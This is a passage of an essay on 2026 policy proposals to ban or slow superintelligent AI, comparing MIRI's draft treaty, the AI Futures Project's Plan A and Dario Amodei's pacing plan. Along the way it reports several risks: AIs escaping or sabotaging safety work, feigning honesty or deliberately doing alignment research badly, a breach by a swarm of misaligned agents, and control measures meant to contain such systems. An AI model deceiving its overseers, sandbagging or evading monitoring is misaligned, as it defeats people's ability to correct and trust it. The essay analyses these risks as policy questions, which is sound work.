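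Prohibitionists were only partly satisfied when company heads and world leaders began to call for a slower pace in September 2026. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls but thought that the urgency of the situation required "practical solutions". In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now rather than wait for another warning shot.

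### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed plan for a ban is the draft by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI released in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary and historical precedents. It appeared again in July 2026 in the proceedings of the AI safety conference IASEAI.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test a system for that ability, the agreement would limit steps towards superintelligence, namely large training runs and certain kinds of research. Anyone who exceeded the limits without permission would be treated as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their stated purpose.

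The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which could act only by unanimous vote. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of tracking chips, reviewing training runs and updating definitions, and either council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, its director-general could change the limits immediately, but the changes would expire after thirty days unless the council approved them.

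*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published on the book's website, gave more power to other countries. Every member would have had a vote in a general conference, and a council of fifteen would have decided most matters by majority. The newer design is quicker and more likely to suit the United States and China. But it is worse by the standard of the consent argument, because people in Brazil or India face the same danger and their governments could only recommend amendments.

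**Limits on training.** The draft sorts training runs by their training compute.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site, and it may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the Technical Body makes an exception |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

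The ban would cover training runs smaller than some that companies have already completed. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by 2025 developers had trained around thirty models with more than 10²⁵, according to MIRI's *Summary*. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need, and because better methods produce more capability from the same compute. Existing models have a separate rule because anyone can download the weights of many large ones. Governments can't stop people from running those models, but they could stop large-scale attempts to improve them.

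**Chips.** Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster of chips with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it under monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are, and owners would keep their chips. Simple arithmetic explains the number sixteen. In training, an H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the time that sixteen of them need to reach the monitoring threshold is

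10²² ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week.

They would need two years to reach the banned level, while a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach it in about three hours. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. It is uncertain how well this would work in practice.

A limit on compute alone would become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, work that now takes two years on sixteen chips would take three days. They therefore want to restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips.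 The Technical Body would classify each topic as monitored or banned. Member countries could not fund, teach or publish research on banned topics.

The research ban is the most intrusive part of the plan, and its authors say they dislike it. They point to precedents such as the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thought of it. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview former AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The authors estimate that leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, which makes this monitoring more practical than it sounds. Even so, Scher has called verifying the ban one of the plan's weak points.

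Under the agreement, people could still use existing models, including services such as ChatGPT, and freely train small ones. Research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and industrial automation would continue. The Technical Body could permit larger training runs for self-driving cars, medical technology or safety evaluations. The agreement would therefore do little about job losses or other harms from existing models.

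### Countries that refuse to join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let others continue, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years, so the draft has to deal with countries that don't join. Under the incentives MIRI describes in a separate post, members would get access to shared computing power, and poorer members would get technical help. Non-members would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and members could refuse to import their AI services.

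If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could take what the draft calls protective actions. These would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans, and could escalate to cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. A member that attacked would have to explain its actions publicly and stop once the threat had gone. Other members would agree not to treat a measured strike as aggression. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and could still be targeted afterwards.

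In its post, MIRI hopes countries would adhere to the agreement at least as well as they have to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining that treaty, and North Korea left it to do the same. The world has survived those failures, but by MIRI's account it would not survive one rogue superintelligence, so the agreement would need a better record than the treaty's. MIRI answers that the supply chain for advanced chips is extremely hard to copy, so if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, no outside country could realistically make state-of-the-art AI chips.

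### How it might begin, and what could make it obsolete

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once. They sketch six stages as one possible route:

1. The United States and China jointly promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each starts tracking its own chips.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other of large training runs.
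3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. The world uses the time to work on alignment, misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. It builds superintelligence safely.

The early stages would be useful even if the later ones never came, and people who oppose a ban could support them.

MIRI acknowledges that the agreement would give up some beneficial uses of AI, surrender the American lead, burden the industry, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. It accepts these drawbacks because it thinks the present course is worse. It argues that if a company built an aligned superintelligence today, between one and ten people might control it. MIRI also acknowledges that no government has the political will for the agreement, but replies that political will for many policies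 is lacking until "it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis or a near miss could change minds quickly.

The more serious problem is that the plan could become obsolete. Scher and colleagues thought it would be sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that AI progress could undermine it. Their draft lets people run existing models because, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer. That assumption already looks doubtful, since Anthropic has now disclosed that Claude writes most of the company's code, and OpenAI has announced an automated research intern. If existing models can do a large part of AI research, limiting new training is not enough. Inspectors would also have to monitor what those models are working on, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive and perhaps impossible.

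### Whether a ban would waste the time it buys

Extra time is valuable only if people can use it. Carlsmith wants it for safety work, much of which AI systems could do. A ban on building more capable systems takes away some of what researchers need to study and some of the help those systems could give them. If the ban offered no way forward, it would only postpone the danger.

Dean Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation, raised a related problem with the Statement. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he asked how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without building it first. He inferred that a ban would require some official institution to build it, which would give a group of governments sole control of the most powerful technology ever made. Ball said this sounded like "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

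Under MIRI's proposal, researchers could use the halt to study existing models and work on alignment, while governments dealt with the problems that even an aligned superintelligence would cause. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment research has a years-long record of success, experts agree that its methods work, and strong controls against misuse are in place. Development would then resume in a cautious project under global monitoring. They do not want to rely on AI to do the alignment research sooner, because early systems might not be good enough at it, more capable ones would be more dangerous, and either kind might be misaligned and deliberately do the work badly.

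This answers the charge that a ban has no purpose beyond delay. Ball's point still partly holds, because a globally monitored project is an official builder, though one that would start only after years of preparation. There is also a tension in MIRI's position, because if the hardest problems appear only in very capable systems, researchers barred from building such systems will struggle to show that they have solved those problems. The more convincing the argument from danger is, the harder the ban would be to lift. Governments could raise the training limit in small steps and study each new generation before allowing the next, but that is close to what supporters of a slowdown want to do now.

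## The case for a verified slowdown agreed by the United States and China

Supporters of a verified slowdown want AI development to continue under a limit that the United States and China raise together, with each able to check that the other is complying. The fullest version of this view is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, which recommends a course called Plan A. Thomas Larsen led the six authors, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, directs the organisation. Their previous scenario, *AI 2027*, forecast a race to superintelligence that ended badly. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

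Plan A is a recommendation written as a story, and the authors stress that it is not a forecast. It describes the years from 2027 to 2040 on the assumption that the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they normally would and cheat when it suits them. Writing out a policy in this detail can show where it would fail, a test the authors call "scenario scrutiny", according to Lawfare. They put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20% in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and at 3–15% in the figures given by Hamamoto (2026) in *What Is AI 2040?*. They think a race at nearly full speed is most likely.

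### From counting chips to superintelligence

In the scenario, companies would reach superintelligence around 2030 if nobody intervened. In 2029 the US president proposes a joint system of regulation, and China accepts. Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement has to be safe even for a country that expects the other to cheat. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing but is not a listed author, explains the main steps in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

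1. The two governments take joint control of new AI chips. They order the few companies that design and make these chips to supply licensed customers alone, and send inspectors to check.
2. They locate the existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to most of the others. Alexander's figure is that they could find 98.5%, and much of the plan depends on that estimate.
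3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that both countries can audit, and install devices that show what the chips are doing.
4. They set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it at the same time and the same rate in both countries. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba go on training and selling models below the ceiling.
5. In the mid-2030s, when AI matches top human experts in every field, they stop raising the ceiling.
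6. They put these AIs to work on alignment, and allow superintelligence once they are confident that it will be safe, around 2040.

The monitoring devices would take a year or two to develop, so the agreement starts with a cruder measure, which Hamamoto describes as a halt to all new training in 2029. People can still use existing models during the halt. Most other countries join that year, and training restarts in 2030. Alexander writes of about ten years of research after the pause at expert level, but by the scenario's dates the whole slowdown lasts about ten years, and only five of them follow that pause.

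Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and can see what the others are doing, but there is no world regulator. Countries other than the United States and China get access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth, but Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". The consent argument therefore applies to Plan A almost as much as to MIRI's draft.

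### What the pause is for

The AIs that do the alignment research might be misaligned, so the plan relies at first on *control*, which means security that would work even if an AI tried to escape or sabotage its work. AIs from different companies monitor one another, and teams of testers keep trying to defeat the monitoring. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan caps AI capability at expert level.

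With these defences in place, researchers would change how they train the AIs, study what the AIs are thinking, and repeat this until they had honest ones. The AIs would only have to be honest enough to do alignment research in good faith. Kokotajlo does not claim that anyone could prove they would stay honest in every situation. He doubts that people could solve alignment in ten years without AI help, but thinks that a billion honest AIs, thinking a hundred times faster than humans, plausibly could in a few years. If they failed, the pause could continue indefinitely.

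Kokotajlo thinks a few months would not be enough, partly because most of the risk is that researchers will mistake an AI that is pretending to be honest for one that is honest. More time gives them more chances to catch such an AI, but it does not guarantee that they will.

### Publishing nearly all AI research

Under *total research transparency*, companies would publish their training code, their methods and the activity logs of the data centres where they train models. Customers' conversations would stay private. The finished models' weights would too, because anyone who had them could remove the safeguards or use the models to build something more dangerous.

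*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a Plan A co-author, gives the reasons. Outside experts could inspect every company's methods, which would make detailed safety rules possible. A company or government would find it hard to train secret loyalties into a model. Smaller firms could catch up, so power would be less concentrated. Companies would have less reason to race if rivals could copy each advance immediately. They would also have less reason to do safety research, since rivals could copy that too, so the author suggests large public subsidies for it.

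The author accepts the obvious objection that publication would help anyone running a secret project, and estimates how much three approaches would reveal.

| Approach | Share of AI progress that a secret project could use | Share of safety-relevant information that outsiders would get |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency: isolated auditors release agreed findings | 24% | 40% |
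| Strict secrecy: auditors send out almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

The first figure assumes that 67% of progress in algorithms and data would leak, along with 10% of progress in model weights, and that each accounts for half the total: 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10% ≈ 38%. By these estimates, which are one person's guesses, openness would give a cheat about five times as much progress as strict secrecy would, but it would also let the rest of the world see what the companies are doing.

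In comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic wanted the opposite policy, with criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge. The critic argued that someone might otherwise publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, which monitoring large data centres would not prevent. The project replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and that Plan A does try to slow work on algorithms. Another participant asked what would happen if only Washington and Beijing had the dangerous algorithm, since each could run it in secret and would know that the other could too.

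The slowdown in algorithmic progress is less secure than it first appeared. According to a further comment, Romeo Dean, one of the authors, has accepted that it has to come mostly from regulation, because researchers like to publish their discoveries even when they don't profit from them. The safety of open research therefore depends on regulators recognising a dangerous line of work before the results are public.

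### Data centres on a rival's doorstep

The authors would rather get more capable AI from more chips than from better algorithms, because inspectors can count chips and governments can switch them off, while nobody can take back a published algorithm. The scenario therefore includes an enormous building programme that gives the world computing power equal to 60 billion Nvidia H100 chips by 2034.

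This creates an *overhang*, a stock of chips and methods that could allow a sudden jump in capability if the agreement failed. Kokotajlo thinks a restarted race could have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. The slowdown would then have made things worse.

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, China could quickly seize the American sites, so the United States would destroy them first, and China would destroy its sites in Canada for the same reason. Each country would then fall back on an agreed reserve of chips, roughly proportional to what it had before the deal. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends the odd locations on the ground that countries would be more likely to fight over distant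 sites, or to leave them running. A summary for policymakers, added in September, proposes a simpler measure, self-destruct switches.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports Larsen's view that the building programme makes sense only if secret projects are a serious danger and both the monitoring and the destruction are reliable. Reliable destruction is the hardest condition to believe. A government would have to destroy some of its most valuable property in the middle of a crisis, just when it most wanted the computing power. It might hesitate, or hope that the other side was bluffing.

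### Why China might accept

Alexander gives two reasons China might agree to a slowdown. Its leaders have much the same worries as American leaders about social disruption and loss of control. China is also losing the AI race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. In the scenario, the United States has better AI and far more chips in 2029, and its lead would keep growing.

The tie applies only to capabilities, since in the scenario the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and robots, China has 20% and everyone else has 45%. Even so, the argument that attracts China ought to trouble Americans, whose country would be giving up a lead. A reader of Tom Davidson's critique of the plan, on the website of the research organisation Forethought, asked how a deal could preserve the present balance of power instead. The authors reply that the lead would belong to a few companies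 or a president rather than to most Americans, and that the resulting AI might be beyond anyone's control. They expect the leading companies to oppose the plan strongly.

Kokotajlo sees a precedent in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, where a country in the lead also restrained itself to get a deal. In the interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo adds that AI is more dangerous to its owner than nuclear weapons are, which should make restraint more attractive. Kokotajlo prefers the comparison with the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials planned together constantly while spying on each other. This shows that rivals can cooperate without trust, but Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union and neither ally doubted that the enemy was real. The alliance also broke down soon after the war. Plan A would have to last for a decade against a danger that many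 officials doubt, and by late 2026 the United States and China had agreed to nothing on its scale.

### Why the authors do not want to go slower

If superintelligence is so dangerous, a longer delay might seem better. Alexander thinks the greatest risk of going too slowly is that the agreement falls apart. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. One of Plan A's authors puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years at about 50%. If the risk were the same every year, the chance of surviving *t* years would be

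*P(t)* = 0.5^(*t*/10)

or 25% after twenty years and about 13% after thirty. This is a strong argument against relying on a halt of several decades. It is also bad news for Plan A, which needs the agreement to hold from 2029 to 2040.

A longer slowdown also gives cheats more time to benefit from hidden chips. On Alexander's account, a country that hid 1.5% of its own chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites an estimate that a secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power, and puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the agreement, or being on course to do so, at around 20%. Better chips and algorithms would also weaken the limits, as MIRI expects under its own plan. Once a university laboratory could train a dangerous AI, inspectors would have to search everywhere. Alexander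 adds that the world would remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might help to prevent.

The co-author also argues that the length of a slowdown matters less than how it is used. Five years in which capable AIs did a great deal of safety research could reduce the danger more than ten years with much less capable AIs, because researchers might spend those ten years studying systems very different from later ones. An agreement would also let everyone accept a "safety tax", a loss of efficiency for the sake of safety. For example, today's models do much of their reasoning in written words that people can check. A company in a race might switch to a faster method that nobody can read. Countries in a verified slowdown could ban that method and use more chips to make up for the lost speed.

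For these reasons, the co-author gives a well-run Plan A a 95% chance of leading to a great future, compared with 50% for a crude ten-year cap on computing power and 20% for no slowdown. Other members of the team are less hopeful. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A. The table below gives estimates by Eli Lifland, another author, that allow for poor execution. The last column shows the range across five authors.

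| Course | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified slowdown (Plan A) | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| Sabotaging China's AI programme to gain time | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| US regulation, without sabotage | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| Racing at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

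Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers, but he does have confidence that Plan A is better than the other courses listed. The gap between 95% and 42% suggests that a lot depends on how well governments carry out the plan.

### An economy with few workers

People living through the slowdown in Plan A would still see rapid economic growth and widespread job loss. In 80,000 Hours' account of the scenario, the economy is growing about 85% a year by 2032–33, governments then limit growth to one doubling a year, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Hamamoto gives growth of about 50% in 2032 and an employment rate that falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. The accounts may differ because the scenario has been revised. All of these figures are assumptions or results of the scenario's own economic model, and Plan A describes them as uncertain.

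Kokotajlo argues that expert-level AIs and robots would amount to a second workforce that doubled once or twice a year. Once it outgrew the human workforce, the whole economy would grow at nearly the same rate. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, strongly suspects that 50% growth in a year is "science fantasy". US growth is usually around 3%. The case for preventing a loss of control does not depend on such rapid growth, but the plan's political appeal does. In the scenario, fees on computing power and robots fund payments to every American adult of $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. People elsewhere receive an average of $1,200 and $9,000 in those years, which the authors call a concession to political reality. With ordinary growth there would be no such fund, and governments would have much less to offer people who lost their jobs.

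The dividend also raises the problem of gradual disempowerment, and Kokotajlo acknowledges that governments may care less about people who are "just mouths to feed". Plan A's protections are open research and many competing AI providers. These make it harder for one group to seize control, but they do not make governments depend on their citizens again.

Around 2040 people also begin handing authority to the AIs. In Alexander's version, human leaders keep control of everyday policy while aligned AIs control the nuclear weapons and can refuse to launch them. In the scenario, the handover goes far enough that people could no longer shut the AIs down. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review, notes that the authors seem careful not to call this decision wise. The plan is meant to prevent people from losing control of AI by accident, but it ends with them deliberately giving up much of that control. Whether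 that counts as disempowerment depends on how much influence they keep and whether the AIs would give the rest back.

### Good leaders and unwritten rules

Alexander admits that the scenario makes American leaders wise "by narrative fiat". A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that politicians would even connect AI with relations with China, and thinks a frightened government would be more likely to take over the AI companies. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* accepts wise leaders as a fair assumption in a positive vision, but asks how anyone would "get and sustain the political will".

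Alexander replies that governments adopt drastic policies during crises, and that those who already have a plan then have the advantage. That is a good reason to write Plan A, but it doesn't show that a government would follow it. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. By that estimate, there is about an even chance that the 2029 deal would come too late. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This could begin without a treaty and would also slow China, because much Chinese progress builds on American work.

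Even willing governments would need a way to settle disagreements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how governments would monitor companies but not how they would decide what to allow. A commenter on the announcement illustrated the problem with an imaginary Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new training method. American regulators suspect that the method has made AI more capable, but by the time they raise the matter, European and American companies have copied it. Months later, the method appears to make AIs more deceptive, and the president has to persuade other leaders to abandon something their companies already use. The commenter doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two in this way.

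The plan's premise is that countries that can see one another's research will discuss anything alarming and perhaps agree to ban it. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* defends this idea in its subtitle, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Openness would certainly give negotiators better evidence, but they could read the same test results and still disagree about how much risk to accept, especially if one country's companies would lose more from a ban. The plan describes monitoring in far more detail than how countries would reach agreement.

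Other critics think the monitoring would create a "global panopticon". Alexander answers in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that people in technology often mistake ordinary regulation for dictatorship. His reply is fair for chip tracking, since few people own a data centre. Inspecting nearly all AI research would be more intrusive, though the inspections would apply to companies and not to their customers.

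### Where the plan parts from prohibition

Both plans start with an agreement between the United States and China, a count of the world's chips and limits on training. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would then hold training below a low limit, possibly for decades, and ban dangerous research. Plan A would restart training after about a year, publish the research and build many more data centres. That plan is based on the view that researchers need more capable AI to solve alignment, whereas Scher and colleagues see more capable AI as the main thing to avoid.

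The AI Futures Project is nevertheless sympathetic to a shutdown, which it calls Plan S, and thinks it might even be better than Plan A. It says people should prefer a shutdown if they expect the agreement to last and think more capable AIs would add more danger than help, and Plan A if they think the agreement is fragile and that such AIs could safely speed up alignment research. It fears that even a well-run shutdown would collapse within about a decade, and that the race would then resume with less of that research done.

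One commenter proposed destroying the factories that make advanced chips, along with the machines inside them, to make a collapse of the agreement less dangerous. Rebuilding might take ten to twenty years, leaving time to revive the agreement. A Plan A co-author replied that this could be as good as Plan A or better, but would make cheating more rewarding. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would give a country little advantage if the world had billions, but might give it a large one if everyone else had destroyed theirs.

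## The case for pacing development while democracies keep their lead

Dario Amodei proposes a plan that companies and democratic governments could begin without China's agreement, which a prohibition and Plan A would both need near the start. Developers would keep building more capable models, but more slowly, while the United States and its allies kept advanced chips from China and sought an agreement with it. The detailed plan is Amodei's, though Sam Altman endorsed the general call to slow down and OpenAI has made its own proposals.

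### Why Amodei came to favour slowing down

*Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei still thought it essentially impossible to slow AI development, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By June he wanted binding regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares frontier models to aircraft, which regulators can ground. Under his proposal, outside experts would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

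In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei explains that two developments persuaded him that testing was not enough. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach. He acknowledges that the breach hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, just as misaligned but more capable, could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

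Amodei also thinks extra time has become more useful. The models of 2023 could not coherently deceive people or act on their own, so studying alignment in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes even one or two more years of that work could greatly reduce the risk.

He still rejects a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that a halt would delay great benefits. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also believes that AI can be built safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. That belief most separates him from MIRI, but as Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier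 Essay*, he asserts it more than he argues for it.

### The three steps

The September essay sets out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives outside inspectors lasting, employee-like access.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
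3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators would come from organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. They would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Without them, nobody outside a company could tell whether it had slowed down. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist David Karpf objects that bank supervisors matter because a government can punish the bank, whereas METR has no such power behind it. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. The first objection is right about voluntary evaluators, and Amodei's November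 proposals partly meet it by giving evaluators a basis in law.

Coordination between companies raises a more basic problem, because they have not agreed what a slower pace would mean. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht asks whether the standard should measure what models can do, how much computing power companies use, or how they split resources between running current models and developing new ones. Competition law also restricts agreements between rivals, and some people think the president could use it to stop the companies from coordinating. Amodei accepts that some of the most useful forms of coordination would need government support.

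His June essay gives more detail on the international side of the plan. Democracies would form a coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking equipment, coordinate their safety rules, and defend one another against hostile uses of AI. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. Countries outside the coalition would not get the chips, which would give them a reason to join, and Amodei hopes that every country eventually will.

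### How far a lead allows democracies to slow down

Under Amodei's plan, democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because beyond that point Chinese projects would overtake them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the reasoning that Chinese developers would take the alignment risks American companies were avoiding and that, if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Treasury Secretary Bessent also fears a Chinese lead, but he concludes that America can't pause, while Amodei concludes that it can use part of its lead to work on safety.

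The lead may last longer than this suggests, because slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. As the AI Futures Project points out, Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American models and could steal American methods, so they would have less to copy. Suppose democracies lead by *L* months and delay their own progress by *S* months, and that a fraction *f* of the delay passes on to China. The remaining lead is

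*L* − (1 − *f*)*S*

so the longest delay that keeps democracies ahead is just under *L*/(1 − *f*). Scher and colleagues put the lead at about six months. If none of the delay passed on, democracies could slow down by up to six months. If half of it did, they could slow down by nearly a year. The half is only an illustration, but even then the plan would barely reach the lower end of the one or two years that Amodei wants.

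Amodei therefore needs a longer lead, which he wants to get through export controls. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said that a country two years ahead could perhaps spend six months of that time on safety, while evenly matched rivals would have no good options. Export controls extend a country's lead by slowing its rival, so the country doesn't have to rush its own work. Anthropic makes a similar case in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, arguing that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei now supports three bills on export controls, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

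Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown at home could make the risk very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argues that this would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably essential. The disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is. Export controls might provide enough time if alignment needs one extra year, but not if it needs ten.

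Bauschard questions the idea of a lead, because one country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and engineers. A better test score does not give a country the capacity to build drones. This is a fair warning against treating every new Chinese model as an emergency. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control and then assuming that it will obey the Chinese state. That charge is weaker, because Amodei considers both possibilities and thinks a Chinese lead would be dangerous either way.

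### Why China would sign

A plan that keeps one side ahead gives the other side little reason to sign. China would have to limit its own AI while the United States kept its lead and continued to withhold the chips China needs to catch up. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to encourage a mutual deal by threatening to throttle China. Plan A addresses the same problem by offering China a tie.

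China's foreign ministry first responded to the appeals for pacing by calling them "fearmongering", a reaction Leicht and Singer attribute partly to fierce opposition to American containment. A growing lead could also provoke the conflict it is meant to deter. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before it was too late.

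Amodei's plan could withstand a Chinese refusal better than Plan A could, because its first two steps do not need China's agreement. China might also want a narrower agreement. Its government gains nothing from a Chinese model that escapes its developers, or from an American one that attacks Chinese networks, and it can cooperate to prevent both without accepting second place. The White House has already taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. Scott Singer thinks China's position may change as its companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

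This reply works for hotlines and shared safety tests. It is much less convincing for a limit on capabilities, which would hold China behind the United States. The reward for cooperating is supposed to be membership of the democratic coalition, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression, which the Chinese Communist Party is unlikely to do. The United States could instead offer to relax its export controls, but Amodei relies on those controls to keep the lead long enough for a slowdown.

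Lifland and his colleagues would reverse the order. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, they would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race. Their policy would then look quite similar to Amodei's, except that the United States would have given up some of its lead to find out whether a deal was possible.

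### Five principles for an American law

In November Amodei offered an early outline of a law that Congress could pass without waiting for anyone else. The law would have five elements.

1. *Risk assessment.* Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would carry out mandatory tests of frontier models.
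3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. *A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.* After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.
5. *Pacing the frontier.* Progress in capabilities would depend on progress in safety. The government could, for instance, block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

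In June, the proposed power to block models covered only deployment. It would now also cover training and a company's internal use of its own model, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The change makes sense after the Hugging Face breach, because a rule about releases does not cover a system that breaks out during testing. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but expects contested judgement calls whatever the process, since nobody can yet measure these risks well.

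Lifland would rather pace development by capping the computing power that companies spend on AI research, because an inspector can check how much they use more easily than a claim that safety has kept up with capability. A cap is cruder, though, because it restricts a careful company as much as a careless one.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. Both conditions make the plan somewhat harder to dismiss as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The plan's prospects improved a little when Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they take over in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders support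 AI legislation but that the White House could be unreceptive.

### What a waiting period would gain

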